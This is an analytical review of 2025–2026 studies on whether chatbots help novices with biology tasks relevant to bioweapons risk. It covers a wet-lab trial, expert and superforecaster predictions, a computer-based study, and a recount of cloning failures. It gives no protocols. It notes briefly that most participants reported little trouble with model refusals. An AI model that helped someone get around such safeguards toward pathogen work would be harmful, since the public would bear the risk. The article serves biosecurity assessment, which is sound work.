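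Novices did better at cell culture than anyone who thought they needed a mentor to learn it would have expected. The summary by Parry and colleagues gives medians only for the combined outcome, so it doesn't show whether the 77 forecasters held that view. A biologist could easily have underestimated novices' manual skills while overestimating their chances of finishing the whole sequence.

The overestimate for the LLM arm is also consistent with research, cited by Hong and colleagues, in which forecasters of social science experiments expected larger treatment effects, on average, than the experiments found. Forecasters may assume that there was a good reason to test the treatment, which could have raised the forecasts here even among people with no strong views about chatbots.

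### Superforecasters and domain experts

Judged by their medians, people with a record of good forecasting did better than people who know laboratory work, and virologists did worst, although the evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks.

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. In the LLM arm, the median prediction was 40% among virologists and 20% among everyone else (p = 0.065). In the internet arm, the medians were 30% and 10% (p ≈ 0.18). When Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the p-values were 0.24 for the LLM arm and 0.73 for the internet arm.

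The median superforecaster predicted about 8% for the internet arm and the median expert 20%, so a p-value of 0.73 is surprisingly high. Because these tests compare averages, it suggests that the groups' averages were much closer than their medians, perhaps because a few superforecasters gave very high numbers.

Parry and colleagues also used bootstrapping, drawing repeated random samples from the people they had surveyed to see how much the results vary. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The researchers call this ordering robust, which seems generous, since the order could have differed in nearly a quarter of the samples.

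A ranking of individuals gives better evidence that the virologists were less accurate. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 people were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the virologists had been as accurate as everyone else, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of none reaching the top 15. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary. The questions are also not independent, because someone who happened to guess low on everything would have done well on many of them.

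One plausible reason for the virologists' error is that the beginners they meet have supervisors. A student who learns these techniques within weeks usually has someone nearby to point out mistakes, whereas the trial's novices had minimal instructions and no teacher. The former Soviet weapons scientist who at first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that production would be easy made a similar mistake. But the survey doesn't test this explanation, and 17 virologists are too few to represent their field.

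The superforecasters may have succeeded partly because they generally expect less from AI. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a tournament about long-term risks. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups performed about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

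On AI, however, the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks. Domain experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

A forecaster who is consistently skeptical about AI would do badly on the benchmarks, where models improved faster than expected, and well on the laboratory trial, where they helped less than expected. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than domain knowledge for predicting trials, but they do not draw a firm conclusion from one noisy result. They are right to be cautious, and the earlier tournament is another reason for caution.

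### Revised estimates of outbreak risk

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes both laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the lower and upper quartiles.

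Skill at predicting the trial had little connection with these views. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median of 0.18%, which is lower than the overall figure, but the difference is tiny compared with the disagreement within either group.

Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered the second survey. After learning the results, 26 of them lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimate, one raised it and eight did not change it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

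The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The 35 people who changed their forecasts split 26 to nine between the two directions, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The size is less clear because the survey report is inconsistent about the original median for all 77 people. The main text gives 0.3%, but a footnote implies 0.2%, and the fall in the median is no larger than that difference.

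The trial's results may not explain all of the change. Before answering again, the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which gave anyone far from the group a reason to move toward it. That probably explains some of the convergence Parry and colleagues found in the second set of risk forecasts, which covered a notably narrower range. Three months of other news could also have changed the forecasters' views. Isolating the trial's effect would have required a comparison group that saw the other forecasts but not the results.

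METR argues that the trial was informative because it surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. That is fair, though nearly half of those who answered again did not change their estimates.

The small revision is defensible despite the large surprise, because the question covered accidents, governments and trained scientists as well as novices, and concerned 2028, when people would have much better models than those in the trial. The forecasters made a notably larger cut to their estimates of the chance that novices could recreate a virus from start to finish. They treated the trial mainly as evidence about what novices can do, and only secondarily as evidence about outbreaks.

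### Conditional forecasts

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If only 5% succeeded at the core tasks, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. With a fivefold uplift, where 25% of the LLM arm succeeded and the internet arm stayed at 5%, the estimate slightly more than doubled to 0.7%. If 50% of the LLM arm succeeded, it was 1.3%.

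These answers are somewhat inconsistent with the first survey. Before learning the results, the median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM arm to succeed and had put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to suppose a similar success rate in 2026, forecasters gave an estimate more than twice as high. The hypothetical trial had a lower baseline, so the LLM arm's success rate was a larger multiple of it, which may explain part of the difference. People who see several scenarios side by side may also feel they should answer each one differently.

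An earlier survey by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), gives another reason for doubt. The median expert estimated the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of 13 possible AI capabilities in the survey. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet lab research, and 78% had a doctorate.

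The median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times.

Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecasts imply that estimates of epidemic risk should have risen to around 1.5% once people learned about o3. But forecasters in the later survey, which began no earlier than August 2025, gave a median initial estimate of 0.3%. The two surveys drew on different mixes of people, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. However, the later survey defined an outbreak more broadly, which should have pushed estimates up. People seem to react less to a capability once it exists than they say they would when it is hypothetical.

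Forecasters in the two surveys also erred in opposite directions. Models could answer virologists' questions sooner than respondents to the first survey expected, but fewer novices succeeded with those models than respondents to the second survey expected. Both errors are possible because a correct answer helps only someone who can ask the right question and carry out the advice. Some of the later forecasters may have raised their predictions for the trial because the benchmark results impressed them.

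The two surveys produced surprisingly similar risk estimates for a much more capable AI. In the first, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the second, the median was 1.3% if half of the participants completed the core tasks. Active Site notes that biologists generally consider the harmless virus in its trial simpler to build than influenza, so the second scenario should be less alarming. Respondents may have focused more on the word "half" than on the task.

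Experts in the first survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals) and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If they are right, whether a given amount of uplift is tolerable could depend on the safeguards in place.

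### Forecasts for a repeat

After learning the 2025 results, most forecasters lowered their predictions for future LLM arms. The median forecast was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 (the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%) and 11% for one in 2030 (8% to 15%).

In an arm of 77 people, 7% is about five successes and 11% is eight or nine, compared with four in 2025. The forecasters therefore expected five years of AI progress to add four or five successful novices. METR's example of a larger future uplift, 15 percentage points, is well above the median forecast even for 2030.

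The 2026 forecast looks too low. It is very close to the previous result, even though that result was uncertain, and it makes little allowance for better models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the models in the trial. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and Parry and colleagues themselves wonder whether the same will happen here. But the 2025 trial gives reason not to assume that better answers will produce many more successful novices.

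A repeat trial of the same size could reveal a large error in the forecast but not a small one. If the true success rate in the LLM arm were 7%, ten or more successes would occur only about 4% of the time, so a result that high would count against the forecast. But if LLMs raised the success rate from 6.6% to 11%, a trial with 77 people per arm would detect the difference only about one time in six.

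METR recommends running such trials about every six months, and Active Site has committed to repeating its own. Nobody appears to have published results from a repeat as of early December 2026.

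## February 2026: large gains on computer-based biology tasks

Eight days after Hong and colleagues published their laboratory results, a second study reported a much larger benefit from many of the same models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems they could solve entirely at a computer. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, or at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

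The 57 participants worked on eight task sets. Six consisted of separate questions, most of them multiple-choice, and the other two were longer exercises in coding and virology. Participants had 90 minutes per question in four of the question sets, up to 13 hours for the long virology exercise, and between four and six hours for the other three sets. The 13-hour limit is often mistakenly described as applying to every task.

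When participants had AI help, they could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers. Company trials usually test one model at a time, which is less realistic because anyone can use more than one chatbot. About a third of the messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

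### How far it was a randomized trial

Ten participants had no science or engineering (STEM) background and held degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the six question sets over two months, following a fixed rule of doing one task with LLMs and the next with the internet alone. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one of the longer exercises, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without LLMs.

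Only the second part is a randomized trial in the usual sense. Alternation removes differences in ability by comparing people with themselves, but it is predictable. Participants chose their next question from a shared spreadsheet, under a rule that sent them to whichever set had the fewest completed tasks. Someone who knew that the next session would include a chatbot could have saved a hard question for it. There's no sign that anyone did, and participants had little reason to, since most were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. This would also have had to happen often to produce gains as large as the study found.

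The small number of participants is a bigger problem. Ten people gave hundreds of answers, and those answers aren't independent, because someone good at questioning a chatbot will be good at it every time. A statistical model can allow for this, but ten people are still a very narrow sample of novices.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, calls both February studies "RCTs" (randomized controlled trials) in its title, but its text more accurately describes this study as a "human benchmark study".

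### What the figure of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was just over 17% with LLMs and about 5% without them, or about 3.4 times as high.

A 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%, which is close to the reported figure given the rounding. The ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27%. If the 5% baseline is right, novices with LLMs were therefore between 2.4 and 5.3 times as likely to answer correctly.

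An odds ratio and a ratio of success rates can differ much more than this. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0 for a correct diagnosis in a trial with 68 medical students. The students were right 77.5% of the time with an LLM and 32.4% without one, a ratio of 2.4.

The adjusted 17% is also lower than any of the average scores Zhang and colleagues quote for novices with LLMs on particular task sets. This can happen when a statistical model estimates the result for a typical person on a typical question, because a few easy questions raise the plain average. The scores for each task set are easier to interpret.

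### Results by task set

Novices did better with LLMs on seven of the eight task sets. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Internet alone | With LLMs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

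The low scores without LLMs partly reflect strict marking. Each question on the first two tests lists between four and ten statements, and participants must select all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time, so novices with only a search engine may not have done much better than guessing on the virology test. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many boxes a participant would have had to change to reach the correct answer, and novices with LLMs did better on this measure too.

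The long virology exercise was the exception, with no benefit from LLMs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because everyone received the published paper describing the exercise's method. Participants therefore had to understand the paper rather than find it, and chatbots are good at finding information. One participant in the internet arm similarly said that an LLM seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved a lot of searching.

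That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and didn't run a version without the paper. The exercise's instructions also left out a required section, so the researchers had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the final part. And with about 15 people per task, the exercise could have missed a moderate benefit.

The randomized part of the study gave mixed results. LLMs helped a great deal on two of the three coding tasks, but everyone in both arms scored zero on the third, and there was no gain on the long virology exercise. The consistent improvements came from the ten people who alternated.

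### Novices with LLMs against experts

Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with an expert average of 22.2%, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques and troubleshooting, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

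The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use LLMs, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison shows that novices with an LLM and more time can match experts on this kind of question, but it doesn't show how the same experts would score with another hour or with the same LLM.

The leads over the experts are also small given how little data there is. If the 27.7% rests on about 120 answers, as the study's counts suggest, a simple 95% interval runs from about 20% to 36%, which includes the experts' score. The interval for the pathogen test also narrowly includes the experts' score. Both intervals would be wider if they accounted for the answers coming from only ten people. The gain over novices without LLMs is far too large to dismiss as sampling error.

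Participants with LLMs got more questions right, but they still got nearly three-quarters of the virology questions wrong and couldn't reliably tell which ones. Of the answers participants gave with 100% confidence, about 45% were correct with LLMs and 35% without. In its own summary, Scale AI goes well beyond this evidence when it says that LLMs can in some cases approximate "years of study in biology" in hours.

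### Why models alone often did better

The researchers also gave the questions directly to the models, with no human involved.

| Task set | Novices with LLMs | LLMs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
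| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, people with access to the models scored only about half as high as the best model did by itself, so they would have done much better by pasting each question into that model and copying its answer.

This is a common pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But when the AI alone was better than the person alone, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

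Their explanation is that people who are weak at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI. In one of the studies they describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI did so 73% of the time, and together they managed 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81% and an AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90% because the people knew enough about birds to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

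In about 83% of the notes from sessions with LLMs, participants made some attempt to check what a model had said, and in about half they expressed doubt about which model to believe. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and had to search elsewhere to decide between them. Checking is sensible, but someone who can't follow the underlying biology will sometimes reject a correct answer after checking it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

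People can also lose accuracy in how they put questions to the model. *ChatBench* (2025) compared users answering test questions with a chatbot to the same chatbot answering them alone. Users with AI usually scored between users alone and the AI alone. The AI alone got the full question and all the answer options, while users introduced ambiguity by asking in their own words. Users sometimes caught the model's mistakes, which partly made up for this.

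Experts using a model may also perform worse than the model does alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers design these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of 74 told participants whether their answers were right. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those ten, but the evidence is tentative and no study varied feedback experimentally. Zhang and colleagues don't describe giving any such feedback, so their participants had little chance to learn which model to trust.

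Comparing the novices with the best model is also somewhat unfair to them, because participants have to choose a model before researchers have marked the answers and can tell which one is best. The novices matched the average model on the pathogen test.

Novices beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a case where human involvement added something. But the result is hard to rely on. The novices' score of 27.8% is what five correct answers out of 18 would give, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online.

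### The claim about safeguards

The study's other prominent finding, that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, is weaker than it sounds because the researchers didn't ask about safeguards directly. An LLM read the notes that participants wrote after each task and labeled those that mentioned trouble with refusals. The 89.6% is the share of participants whose notes didn't get that label, and some of them may have run into refusals without writing about them.

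The labels also look imprecise. The same process recorded a refusal by an LLM for 22% of participants in the condition without LLMs, though some may have been recalling earlier sessions. The published percentages fit a denominator of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so they probably don't count individuals. The large improvement in scores is better evidence that safeguards didn't block most of the help, though many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory work, which there is no reason to refuse.

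### How the result compares with expert expectations

The results fit the warnings that followed after the virology test was published in 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argued that AI systems risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". Zhang and colleagues showed that amateurs can get much of this expert-level performance from the models, at least on computer-based tasks, but did not test whether that makes them capable threat actors.

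Parry and colleagues collected predictions for the laboratory trial, but no numerical forecasts are known for this study. The nearest forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, concern models working alone, and some of them predicted progress years later than it happened. This is a guess, but people who underestimated the models would probably also have underestimated novices using them.

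The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, lower than a simple prediction from the benchmarks. o3 scored 43.8% by itself when SecureBio published the test, so anyone who assumed that a novice with o3 would perform like o3 would have expected about 44%.

### Why this does not contradict the laboratory trial

The effects in the two February studies seem to differ, and the laboratory trial's low statistical power doesn't explain the difference. If LLMs had multiplied the completion rate for the core tasks by 3.4, about 17 of the 77 people in the LLM arm would have finished, but only four did. The trial's interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.62, so the trial provides fairly strong evidence against a gain as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found.

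Better models can't explain the difference either, because both studies mostly used models from the first half of 2025. If anything, the laboratory participants had easier access, since their models ran without safety classifiers.

The most likely reason is that the studies measured different things. Participants in the computer study only had to submit the right answer, which an LLM can produce directly, while those in the laboratory study also had to act on it. The laboratory study's main outcome also required success at three separate tasks over eight weeks, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly scored one question at a time.

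High baseline success rates explain part of the gap, but only for the easier laboratory tasks. More than 55% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, so even if everyone in the LLM arm had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been only 1.8. For the three core tasks together, the baseline was 6.6%, close to the 5% in the computer study, which left room for a large gain.

The two studies agree best where their subjects overlap. Molecular biology was the test where novices with LLMs stayed behind the experts, and molecular cloning was the laboratory task where the LLM arm did slightly worse than the internet arm. Participants in the computer study also started with questions that experts had written, so they did not have to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues stress this advantage.

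## Why novices failed: wrong advice or missing hand skills

The laboratory trial found no sign that mid-2025 models helped more novices complete the three core tasks, but it wasn't designed to show why novices failed. They may have lacked hands-on skill, as scholars of past weapons programs would have predicted. If so, better chatbots may change little. Or the models may have given them bad advice, in which case newer models could help much more.

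### Evidence on hand skills

The LLM arm had its clearest lead in cell culture, which depends on touch and eyesight, and fell slightly behind in molecular cloning, which begins with a computer-based design problem. If hand skill had been the main obstacle, LLMs should have helped most with computer work and least with work like cell culture. Active Site also lists "assisting tasks involving tacit knowledge" among the ways the models seemed to help.

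Micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) is nearly all hand skill. Roughly four in five people in each arm eventually passed this warm-up task, but the LLM arm seems to have learned it faster. Hong and colleagues report medians of about two days and five attempts for the LLM arm, compared with three days and eight attempts for the internet arm. The difference in speed was significant in one statistical test but not in another, so this is only suggestive.

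Fourteen people in the LLM arm produced the virus, but only four completed all three core tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the other ten had completed both of those tasks and failed only at cloning. Clumsiness is unlikely to explain all ten failures, although some of these people may have run out of time.

Hand skill could still explain many of the failures in virus production. In the LLM arm, 53 people succeeded at cell culture, a prerequisite for producing the virus, but only 14 of them (26%) produced it. In the internet arm, nine of 42 did (21%). Some of the others may never have tried, since participants chose what to work on.

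Participants' use of YouTube also fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. In the internet arm, each standard deviation increase in YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success at cell culture (interval 0.99 to 2.67), compared with 1.08 times in the LLM arm. Perhaps the chatbots replaced some of what the videos taught, but the difference between the arms could easily be due to chance.

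### Recounting the cloning task

In the cloning task, participants first had to choose the right DNA components from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them, which needed only a computer. They then had to do the work at the bench.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how well they had made these choices. The team focused on the choice of components because every later step depended on it and because they expected an LLM to get it right if it had enough context. The notebooks also made it fairly easy to check which components each person had used.

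The original figures suggested that the novices lacked hand skills. Of the 77 people in the LLM arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those were coded as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so 44 people appeared to have started with the right components and failed at the lab work.

That coding was too generous because it gave people credit if their request included the right components, even if they had also asked for several wrong ones. Someone who requested the entire bank would presumably have passed. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what people used in their last attempt.

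| Stage of the cloning task, LLM arm | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to the LLM arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who didn't complete cloning, 31 had the wrong components or the wrong method at the end. Another 17 had never requested materials, some probably because they had dropped out or were busy with other tasks. The other 17 failed despite choosing the right components and method, far fewer than the 44 in the original coding.

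The recount nearly doubles the success rate at the bench, from 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding to 41% (12 of 29) among those who had made both choices correctly.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as" 41%, but nobody randomly assigned those 29 people to have the right components. They found them by asking better questions, checking the answers or working things out for themselves, and people who do that are probably also more careful at the bench. People with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the same may well be true of cloning. The other 31 might therefore have done worse even with the right components.

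Counting only the last attempt may also raise the success rate. Suppose someone had the right components in the third week, failed at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones. The recount excludes that person for choosing the wrong components, although their first failure was practical. Everyone who succeeded stays in the count, so excluding such people raises the rate.

The 41% figure could also be too low, because someone who found the right components only in the last week had little time to practice with them and might have succeeded with an earlier start. Still, it seems more likely to be too high than too low. With only 29 people, a simple 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

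Bad choices probably prevented between zero and about 13 successes in the LLM arm, and this rough range is more useful than the single figure. If none of the 31 people who chose wrongly would have succeeded with the right choices, the success rate among the 60 who requested materials would have stayed at 20%. If all 31 had done as well as the 29 who chose correctly, it would have been 41%.

Even the 17 who made the right choices but still failed didn't necessarily lack hand skill. The task required two DNA constructs that each matched their design almost exactly. Twenty-two people in the LLM arm made at least one nearly correct construct. Ten of them never completed the pair, though they could evidently do the bench work at least once.

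The recount also can't show by itself that the models made anyone worse off. Novices in the internet arm faced the same choices without a chatbot, and 14 of them completed the task. We would need the same breakdown for both arms to tell whether the models made the choices worse or just failed to improve them. Hong and colleagues found that LLM users submitted their first request for materials sooner, but got to a correct request at about the same rate as the internet arm. That comparison relies on the generous coding, but it suggests that the models helped people decide faster without improving their decisions much.

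### Why novices got wrong answers and used them

Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The transcripts suggest that this depended heavily on the task. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the models to analyze particular DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and they frequently got both wrong.

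This difference makes sense because standard instructions for keeping cells alive are widely available and work for almost anyone, so a model can answer well without knowing much about the person asking. But the answer to the cloning problem depended on the specific components in the bank, and a novice might not have known which information to give the model.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models' high test scores didn't turn into success in the laboratory. The first is that novices can't spot bad answers or think of the right follow-up questions. They contrast novices with the trained researchers who used AI systems successfully in recent projects, and who could judge the suggestions and discard the bad ones.

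Their second explanation is weak elicitation, meaning that participants may not have known how to get the best answers from the models. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of them weren't ignoring the models. A single four-hour course before the trial may have been too little, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials train people more intensively and more often. Heavier users did no better, which fits this explanation because asking more questions helps little if the questions are poor, but it fits the first explanation equally well.

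The researchers point out that two explanations could both be true. Benchmarks may overstate how much LLMs help an untrained novice, and the trial may understate how much they would help a novice who had learned to use them well. Testing both would take separate trials, one with untrained novices and one with novices trained to use LLMs.

Poor elicitation is also hard to separate from bad advice, because a vague question can produce a wrong answer from a model that would have answered a clear one correctly, and the transcript shows a wrong answer either way. METR's list of unsolved challenges for future trials includes how to teach novices to use each new model and how to find the bad advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. Finding it takes a lot of work, and the recount of the cloning task came out almost nine months after the trial's results.

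The disagreement over whether novices failed because of "bad advice" or "missing tacit knowledge" is partly about terms. An experienced biologist would probably have noticed that a model had recommended the wrong components, and noticing this is itself a kind of tacit knowledge. The recount is therefore good evidence that novices didn't fail only because they lacked hand skills, but they may still have failed because they lacked an expert's judgment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that people who need a model's help can't recognize its bad advice describes the cloning failures well.

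The distinction still matters for predicting how much newer models will help novices. A novice who can't spot a model's errors is much less likely to fail when the model makes few of them. A better model helps with poor hand skills only to the extent that it is a better teacher.

### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, including recommending the wrong components and the wrong method. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much worse than the newer ones. Torres had said in May that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

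The finding about poor prompts may matter more for novices. If a model gives a good answer to a poor prompt, users need less prompting skill, and one of the trial's two explanations for failure becomes much weaker. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

That prediction is reasonable, but a better answer from a model doesn't show that the person using it will do better. The user still has to describe the problem to the model, believe the answer and carry it out. Zhang and colleagues found in a computer-based study that novices using a model can score far below the model alone, so much of the model's ability can be lost before lab work begins.

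The trial's counts allow a rough estimate of what better advice could achieve. If all 60 people in the LLM arm who requested cloning materials had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the arm's 77 participants (32%) would have completed cloning, compared with 18% in the internet arm. The risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that people given the right answers would succeed as often as the 29 who found them for themselves.

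The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been smaller, because perfect cloning advice could have added at most the ten people who had succeeded at both other core tasks but not cloning. If 41% of them had completed cloning, four more people would have finished, making eight in the LLM arm compared with five in the internet arm. The risk ratio would have been about 1.6, still not a statistically significant difference. Even if all ten had succeeded, 18% of the LLM arm would have completed the core tasks, well below the median forecast of 27%.

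Bad advice on cloning is a good explanation for the LLM arm's poor results in that task, but it can't fully explain why so few people completed the whole sequence, because virus production was also a bottleneck. These calculations leave out the possibility that a newer model would also give better advice on virus production.

Active Site also suggests that success rates were low in both arms because people had too little time. Someone with six months instead of eight weeks might recover from several wrong answers, and the trial can't show how many participants would eventually have succeeded.

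### How long laboratory skills take to learn

A week before the recount appeared, SecureBio published a broader attack on the idea that inexperience keeps people safe. Jia and colleagues, who draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They arrange them roughly as follows:

| Skill | Time to learn |
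| --- | --- |
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers but claim that the simplest forms of misuse don't require them. As evidence that ordinary people can learn basic skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international engineering biology competition, each year. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues add that training materials are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount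 of error.

Most of these examples are limited evidence about people working alone. Biology students have teachers, and the question for security is usually what someone can learn without one. The teenagers are a better example, but a few successes don't show how many others tried and gave up. The times in the table may also be unreliable, because they are experienced scientists' estimates, and the virologists in the forecasting survey were badly wrong about how many unsupervised beginners would succeed.

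In the trial, the internet arm's results in pipetting and cell culture support the first row of the table quite well. Most of that arm failed at cloning and virus production, but this doesn't refute the second row, because 156 hours is only about four weeks of full-time work, at the short end of "weeks to months". The failures do show that learning the basic techniques in a few weeks doesn't mean a novice can complete a whole task in that time.

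Skeptics put more weight on troubleshooting. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times in May that putting genetic material into cells isn't enough to produce a dangerous virus. In his view, a researcher has to know why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, and textbooks alone can't teach that.

Imperiale and SecureBio both think that diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes expertise, but they disagree about how often someone on the simplest route would run into a failure that isn't already documented. If most failures are common ones, a persistent novice could learn to handle them in months, and a chatbot might shorten that considerably. If unusual failures are frequent, the novice needs either years of experience or a model that can troubleshoot reliably from a beginner's description. The trial can't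 settle this, because it used a harmless virus that is simpler to build than influenza and provided a fully equipped laboratory.

The two SecureBio articles shouldn't count as independent support for each other, since they come from the same organization and share an author, Nelly Mak. The recount is stronger evidence because it uses records of what participants did, while the article on tacit knowledge relies mostly on professional experience.

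Brent and McKelvey at RAND had gone further in December 2025, before the trial's results were public, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They used this case and earlier efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses to identify general elements of success in technical projects, and argued that a language model can put those elements into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate.

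The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult technical work without an expert's help. But the case was chosen because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often such attempts fail. It also involved chemical synthesis, which doesn't require keeping living cells healthy for weeks.

Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models have a similar weakness, because the two knew what to ask and could recognize a good answer, and nobody had to carry out the instructions. In the trial, novices used newer models, but 31 of the 60 who requested cloning materials still ended up with the wrong components or method. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion that models could already guide motivated users was therefore too strong for people without training, though it may be closer to the truth for people who already know some biology.

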